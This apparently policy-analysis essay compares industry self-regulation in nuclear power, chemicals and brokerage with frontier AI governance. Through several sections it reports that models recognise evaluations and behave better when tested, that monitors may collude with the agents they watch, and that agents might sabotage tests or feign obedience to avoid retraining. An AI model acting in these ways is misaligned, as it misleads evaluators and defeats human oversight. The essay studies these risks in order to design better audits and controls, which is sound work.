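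The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them appear to pollute more, and the data did not cover every aim of the programme, such as planning for emergencies. The oil spill commission cites a more favourable analysis, in which executives of leading companies used industry meetings to press laggards to comply. But strong pressure should have had a measurable effect on emissions.

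The industry eventually accepted part of the criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme who pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security scheme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in reforming the programme.

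### FINRA and compulsory membership

FINRA, the model for several proposals on AI, has the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. It can fine and suspend American brokerage firms and their staff, and bar people from the business. The SEC can overturn its decisions, but a broker cannot escape them by resigning.

Compulsory membership also makes FINRA's effect hard to measure, because no comparable group of brokers exists outside it. FINRA has disciplined many firms and individuals but has missed large frauds. Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford each ran a brokerage under the supervision of FINRA or its predecessor while cheating investors for years, and the SEC was also slow to stop them.

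FINRA's examiners also have an easier task than AI evaluators would, because they check firms against detailed written rules, such as those on handling customers' money. The Council on Foreign Relations article on a FINRA-style body for AI warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". It adds that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, whereas a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies.

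### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Differences between the three schemes probably explain much of the variation in their results. King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", and noted that INPO had fewer members, weaker competition between them and the backing of a regulator. The table adds two conditions, that nearly every company belongs and that the policing body does not lobby. Three cases cannot prove that any one condition is necessary.

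| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care, 1989–1996 | FINRA | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | Yes, through public fear and shared payments | Partly, through reputation | Partly, through investors' confidence | Holds in part |
| Skilled inspectors from outside the company | Yes | No | Yes | Holds in part |
| A penalty that members cannot avoid | Yes, through the insurer and the NRC | No | Yes | Does not hold |
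| A regulator ready to act on findings | Yes, the NRC | No formal link | Yes, the SEC | Holds in part |
| Nearly every company belongs | Yes, apart from some newcomers | No | Yes | Does not hold |
| Weak commercial rivalry | Mostly | No | No | Does not hold |
| Policing body kept apart from lobbying | Yes | No | Mostly | Undecided |

After the Hugging Face break-in, the government demanded incident reports from every AI company, not only OpenAI. A worse accident could bring rules that bind them all. But a rival's accident may also bring in business, because a customer who loses faith in ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. Other American nuclear companies did not gain from the accident at Three Mile Island, which held back the whole industry for more than three decades.

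The law could expose AI developers financially to each other's accidents, as it did for reactor operators. If the six signatories of the White House accord each had to pay up to $2 billion for damage that another could not cover, each would have a financial reason to ask how the others monitor their models. But a careless developer could then shift some of its losses onto careful ones, so the scheme would also need inspections like INPO's.

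METR's access at Anthropic is similar in depth to an INPO inspection, but no organization inspects every developer against the same criteria. INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from rival utilities would be much harder to copy, because a Google engineer inspecting a rival could learn how to speed up Google's own models. Michael Bromwich raised a similar concern about oil companies' trade secrets when he was the US official in charge of offshore drilling.

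No private body can yet force a frontier developer to do anything, and the planned Standards Authority may not change that. INPO shows that penalties can come from outside the policing body. An insurer or large customer that dealt only with certified developers could have a similar effect, though a developer with enough money could insure itself.

European and American officials already have some power over AI developers, but evaluators have no regular channel to those officials. In the US nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) meets quarterly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and must report serious problems to it. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar channel for licensed auditors of the largest AI developers, if Congress passes it.

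**Membership.** Only a handful of companies train models at the frontier, so signing them all up looks easier than in the chemical industry, with its roughly 1,500 firms. But Microsoft did not sign the accord, Chinese developers would have little reason to obey an American body, and new companies keep catching up. INPO's trouble with reactor start-ups shows that newcomers may not feel bound by an accident that predates them.

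When INPO began, most utilities were regulated monopolies and had little to lose by sharing safety lessons. They continued to share these lessons after parts of the market opened to competition, although they kept costs and marketing data private. Brokers also compete, and FINRA still disciplines them, which suggests that rivalry does less harm when membership is compulsory. A voluntary body for AI would face strong rivalry without the protection of compulsory membership.

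**Lobbying.** INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because that would damage its credibility. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and fought regulation. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had fallen to the "lowest common denominator", and the government adopted many of those standards as rules. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, even though many of the same companies worked in both. The Standards Authority's founders could bar it from lobbying when they write its charter. They would lose little by this, since they already lobby on AI law in their own names.

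## Where the analogy to firms and inter-firm networks fails

Organisation scholars had in mind businesses such as nuclear utilities, chemical companies and stockbrokers. Coase, Williamson and Powell wrote about companies that employ people, buy things they can inspect and lose money when they organise badly. Frontier developers differ from these companies, so several of the theory's assumptions hold for routine safety work but fail for the most serious dangers. The assumption that people do the work inside a firm has only recently begun to fail.

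### Costs that fall outside the bargain

In *The Economics of Governance*, Williamson (2005) describes his subject as mainly "an exercise in bilateral private ordering", in which the parties to an exchange create the arrangements that keep it working. This is a sensible starting point for a builder and a subcontractor, who bear most of the losses from a bad arrangement, but a developer and its auditor would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

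In a hypothetical example, a developer and an auditor can contract for a quick audit, which costs them 10 in total, or a thorough one, which costs them 30. Outsiders face expected harm of 100 after the quick audit and 40 after the thorough one. The two parties will choose the quick audit because it costs them less, even though the total cost, including harm to outsiders, is 110 rather than 70. Williamson's cost curves lead to the same choice because they leave out the harm to outsiders.

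As Williamson recounts, Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) showed that the problem of harm to outsiders would vanish if transactions cost nothing. In the audit example, outsiders would gain 60 from a thorough audit that costs 20 more, so they could pay the developer to buy it and still be better off. But the outsiders include anyone whose bank or hospital a runaway model might attack, and they have no practical way to find one another, agree on a price and collect the money. Coase's argument explains why the harm persists, but it gives the developer and the auditor no reason to reduce it.

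Some of the harm does come back to the developer. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four routes: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. An insurer may charge a careless company more, for example, and a large customer may refuse to buy from it. Their evidence from other markets includes owners of commercial buildings, who fitted new roofs and made other improvements when insurers raised premiums. They write the value of an AI investment to a company as

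RAV = E(X) − λσ(X).

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. E(X) leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody includes it. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers include part of that harm by reducing the company's returns.

Reputation and liability deter a company less as the possible harm grows beyond what the company is worth, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that a developer worth $900 billion would gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, and that doing so adds a 0.5% chance of an accident costing $3 trillion. The expected harm is $15 billion, so the early release does more harm than good. But the developer's own expected loss is only $4.5 billion, even if courts and customers would ruin it completely, so it goes ahead. Reputation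 and liability can work well against an accident that costs $100 million, because the developer could pay for all of it.

Insurers can also pay only so much, though their limit is higher. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass insurers' largest losses to investors and so increase the money available to cover them. They do not claim that markets alone would protect society.

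Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, asked why governments rely so heavily on public agencies that nearly everyone considers inefficient. He answered that public agencies, like every other form of governance, suit some transactions and not others. His main example was foreign affairs, where a diplomat who saves money but misleads the government has failed. Williamson called this danger a probity hazard. Mahoney, in *The societal challenge of the interplay of probity hazards*, describes it as a situation in which some people are extremely vulnerable and adequate safeguards are hard to build.

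Deciding whether it is safe to release a model that could help build a biological weapon carries a similar hazard, because the people at risk cannot check the judgement. By Williamson's reasoning, an agency's weak financial incentives, secure jobs and strict procedures become advantages in such a case, even though they make it slow. The theory that explains why companies so often manage without public authority therefore also provides an argument for it here.

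But a diplomat's probity consists largely of loyalty to the government, whereas a safety inspector may have to displease the government as well as the developer. *Governance as integrity* (2019), which uses the history of internal oversight at the United Nations to critique Williamson's approach, considers independence alongside probity. A licensing office that answered only to the White House might have the loyalty that Williamson valued but too little independence.

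### No second trial

Williamson expected companies to organise themselves sensibly because they look ahead and protect themselves against trouble, and because competition exposes their mistakes. He wrote that a merger with no good reason behind it would "presumably be recognized" and "undone", and sooner if the company had active rivals.

Foss and Klein (2005) point out in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics* that almost all empirical work on the theory relies on this assumption and that hardly anyone has tested it. Researchers see only the arrangements that companies chose, and infer from them which arrangements work. In one of the few tests, Lasse Lien and Peter Klein found that companies in the early 1980s tended to leave industries that fitted poorly with their other businesses. But breaking up conglomerates was in fashion then, and the result may not apply to the choice between market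 and hierarchy. Foss and Klein conclude that competition reliably favours good arrangements only where it puts strong pressure on bad ones. Poorly run companies can survive for years if their competitors are no better.

Among frontier developers, competition may favour the wrong arrangement. Suppose that five developers save time and money with lax controls, which give each a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one in three years is about 74%. By then a careful sixth developer would probably have lost customers to them, and its investors might conclude that strict controls are unprofitable. Williamson expected active rivalry to correct mistakes faster, but here it would have spread one. If a catastrophe did happen, the correction could come too late to help.

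Foresight could make up for the lack of trials if developers knew what to look for. Foss and Klein cite the economist David Kreps's objection that contract theory assumes the parties cannot describe in advance everything that might happen, yet can predict exactly how well each possible arrangement will turn out. A developer that cannot say how its next model might fail is poorly placed to judge which audit contract would limit the damage.

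Small accidents can supply some of the missing trials. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage but led OpenAI to tighten its controls and Anthropic to search its own records. Developers can learn this way as long as small accidents have the same causes as large ones, which is probably true of escapes from test environments. But they would get no such warning from a model that misbehaved only when it expected to succeed.

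A company's past arrangements can also limit its later choices, according to research by Nicholas Argyres and Julia Liebeskind that Foss and Klein describe. A redaction clause that OpenAI and Apollo accepted for a four-month pilot could easily become the starting point for audits of much more dangerous models. Citing a study of the Polish pork trade, Foss and Klein suggest that the most adaptable arrangements may be best where conditions change quickly.

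### Giving orders to a model

*The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) assumes that people have limited foresight and may exploit others. Managers govern such people by supervising them, promoting good performers and dismissing poor ones. These methods work because employees understand what the manager wants and care about keeping their jobs.

A capable model can understand instructions, but it has no clear equivalent of pay or dismissal. The developer can retrain the model, restrict its access or switch it off. If training has left the model with aims that retraining would remove, the prospect of retraining gives it a reason to appear obedient. Williamson described a similar problem among people, citing findings by the sociologists Robert Merton and Alvin Gouldner that workers adapt to tighter control in ways their managers did not intend.

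Employees also behave better when an inspector is watching, but they often cannot tell an undercover inspector from a customer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. Each model had to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from safety and capability tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored highest in their family, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

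A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. However, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. Tests of such a model would make it look safer than it is.

The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 85% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1.5% of their tests, less than a sixth of the true rate. A second evaluator who runs the same tests will get the same misleadingly low rate, so adding auditors helps only if they test differently. Managers, auditors and rival companies that rely on the tests would all make the same error.

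For example, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that standard tests failed to tell ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that its makers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

In other respects, a developer has more power over a model than an employer has over a person. It can record everything the model does, run copies of it through the same situation thousands of times and examine their internal activity. It can also suppress the model's awareness of a test, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described. These powers could make command work better on models than on people, if developers use them and can interpret the results. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough, because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The number of times it mentions a test is therefore only a minimum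 for the number of times it recognises one.

### AI staff inside the hierarchy

Models are also becoming part of the workforce that is supposed to control them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work that month, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general request while people supervised, corrected its course and approved the result.

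The employer in Coase's theory of the firm directs workers and can see roughly what they do. No manager could follow 30,000 agents, so other AI systems do most of the watching. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. These figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and the 50 are not a random sample, because automated systems first filter and summarise the flags. A person will therefore probably never see a problem that the automated systems miss.

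Internal checks that rely on separate reviewers, such as Schuett's three lines of defence, are weaker when the reviewers are copies of the same model. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, 1% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, 10% get past both. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. An organisation chart could show three separate lines when one model did much of the work in all of them.

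The people who remain also slow the work down, which gives developers a reason to involve them less. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input, so removing all of that waiting could let a session finish up to five times sooner. A company that insists on human approval gives up that speed, and may have to compete with rivals that don't.

Pistillo and colleagues are most concerned about what they call a misalignment cycle, in which an agent with aims its developer did not intend could influence the training of the next model or sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor would then be more capable and similarly misaligned. Using agents could also remove a more ordinary check, the employee who thinks an order is dangerous and refuses it, resigns or warns somebody outside the company. When agents carry out the order,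 fewer people know about it, and developers mostly train agents to follow instructions.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a developer needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap by adding errors and raising the stakes, but it can also narrow it by helping people check far more work than they could alone. OpenAI's September breach shows both effects, since automated monitoring caught it quickly but people were slow to stop the run.

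Pistillo and colleagues find that people at these companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions on whether to go ahead. Their employer's business is assessing developers, so it would gain from the independent checks they recommend. But the figures on human review come from the developers themselves and are hard to dismiss on those grounds.

### What a contract can verify

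One of Williamson's examples of a long, incomplete but workable contract is a 32-year agreement under which the Northwest Trading Company supplied coal to the Nevada Power Company. If events made the terms unfair to one side, both companies had to work promptly and in good faith to correct them. The company that complained had to provide supporting data. If the two could not agree within 60 days, an arbitrator would decide.

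This procedure suits coal because both companies can weigh it, test its quality and look up what others pay for it. An arbitrator between a developer and an evaluator could find out whether the developer had handed over the agreed records and the evaluator had run the agreed tests, but those facts would not settle whether the model was safe.

Sometimes the evaluator cannot reach a conclusion either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursued the aims its developer intended. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Declining was honest, but the developer could still release the model.

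Even things that are easy to measure can drop out of an audit, whereas a coal supplier could hardly remove the weighing of the coal from its contract partway through delivery. As part of its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR planned to check how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, the check was dropped from the study's scope partway through.

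Courts are little help to the public here. Generally, only the parties to a contract and anyone they meant to benefit can sue for a breach of it. Suppose the auditor of Calder, the invented developer, had missed the gap in Calder's monitoring without breaking the contract. If an unmonitored model then damaged a hospital's records, the hospital would have no contract to enforce. It could sue Calder for the harm, but it would first have to discover the gap and prove that it mattered.

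Williamson would reply that courts matter less than lawyers think. He cites the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who found that people settle most disputes without a court, often better than a judge with limited knowledge could. This argument applies well to disputes between a developer and an evaluator, who understand a contested redaction better than any judge. But in commercial disputes, the people who would object to a bad settlement are usually parties to it, while a developer and an evaluator can agree on terms that suit them both and leave the public less informed.

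### Rivals who did not choose one another

The partners in Ménard's hybrids choose one another and pool a few assets, but keep control of their core ones. An exchange of information about attacks on AI models fits this pattern, because a developer can share a newly discovered flaw without giving up anything important.

An agreement on the pace of development would limit each developer's central asset, its ability to build better models quickly, which largely determines its value. Ménard warns that a partner may use a hybrid to capture the others' customers, and frontier developers are already trying to capture one another's. The gains are also harder to share because most of the benefit of a slower, safer race would go to the public. Developers would have little extra income to divide, and each would still bear the cost of delay.

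The networks Powell describes rely on companies expecting to need one another again. AI developers may not expect this, because some of them think the race could have a lasting winner. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's statement that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this has little reason to help a rival that may not be around to return the favour.

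Developers also cannot choose who else is at the frontier. BetaKit reported that six countries, including Canada and France, and ten AI companies had signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere signed. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not, and neither did the American or Chinese governments. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements, but neither agreement includes everyone whose cooperation would matter, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments.

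A network can still be useful if a rival refuses to join, because its members benefit from exchanging threat information. They could also sustain a short slowdown if the developer outside the network were a year behind, but not if it were a month behind. American nuclear utilities, like frontier developers, did not choose one another, but shared exposure to each other's accidents held them together. Frontier developers are much less exposed to each other's accidents.

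### What survives and what to redesign

Williamson's warning about promises made inside a firm carries over best. He illustrated it with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and told them to tighten the ropes if he asked for release. Williamson imagined an exception to this order for a real danger to the ship. The crew could not then have told an honest warning from a trick, because nobody knew the sea as well as Odysseus. A developer that promises strict safeguards unless a rival's conduct justifies loosening them makes the same kind of exception, and it too knows more than anyone who might object.

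Odysseus could delegate the decision, but Williamson saw three problems with that. The ship would lose its best navigator's judgement, the deputy might serve his own interests, and a committee might decide too late. The first two problems apply to an auditor who knows less than the developer and hopes to renew the contract, and the third applies to a board committee that meets quarterly. Every available arrangement has faults, so it is useful to compare them by asking Williamson's usual question, "As compared with what?"

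The theory also remains a good guide to matching routine work with the right form of governance. The other assumptions need different repairs:

| Assumption | Where it still holds | Change in design |
|---|---|---|
| The parties bear the costs | Accidents the developer could pay for | Give a public body rights under the audit contract |
| Competition removes bad arrangements | Small accidents that people notice | Rehearse failures; make contract terms expire |
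| Behaviour under inspection is typical | Tests that a model cannot recognise | Report how recognisable each test is; monitor real use |
| Managers can follow the work | Decisions that people still make | Reserve certain decisions for people and test their judgement |
| Partners can verify performance | Records, coverage and response times | Pay for measured results; publish failures to reach a conclusion |
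| Partners choose one another and share gains | Exchange of threat information | Do not rely on goodwill to limit pace |

The first change may need no new law. A developer and an evaluator could agree that the evaluator will report any serious danger to a named agency and that the agency may enforce this duty. The public would then have a representative with rights under the contract. Developers may refuse such a clause, and it would not address harms too large for anyone to compensate, so there is still a case for public rules on the worst risks.

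Rehearsal can make up for some of the missing second trials and give contracts something to measure. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a developer plant faults, such as code changes containing a backdoor, throughout its agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows in advance. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

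If 14 of 200 planted faults got through, the measured miss rate would be 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Planting more faults would narrow that range, so a contract should specify how many the evaluator will plant as well as the acceptable miss rate. Real performance will probably be somewhat worse than measured, because people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues would also measure the time from an agent's action to a human repair, including the wait for an alert and for somebody to read it. If that time grew, a government could see that reviewers were falling behind before an accident made it obvious.

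Evaluators can make their tests harder for models to recognise as tests. In one method that Li and colleagues discuss, evaluators take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have a model write a new one, so most of the text comes from real use. Their software also measures how easily models identify a set of tests, and an auditor could report that score beside the test result. Readers would then know to discount a perfect safety score on a test that the model almost always recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by people, standardising outside evaluators' access and strengthening safeguards after release. Of these, stronger safeguards matter most if tests continue to get easier to recognise.

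For AI staff, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that developers list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting agents down. Developers would report any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. They would also plant bad proposals among those that agents submit and count how often people reject the planted ones, since a person who approves everything exercises no control. Monitoring agents with a different model from their own would make shared blind spots less likely, although a developer may hesitate to show its most secret work to a rival's model.

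Voluntary pacts between developers should be limited to what Ménard's hybrids do well, which is pooling assets that each member can share without much loss. Limits on the pace of development need either separate contracts with a common auditor or a legal duty, because both can work between companies that do not trust one another. A legal duty can also bind a company that would never have joined a pact. Any pact that limits pace should state in advance the capability at which a newcomer must meet the same terms, so that existing members cannot change the threshold once they know who is approaching it.
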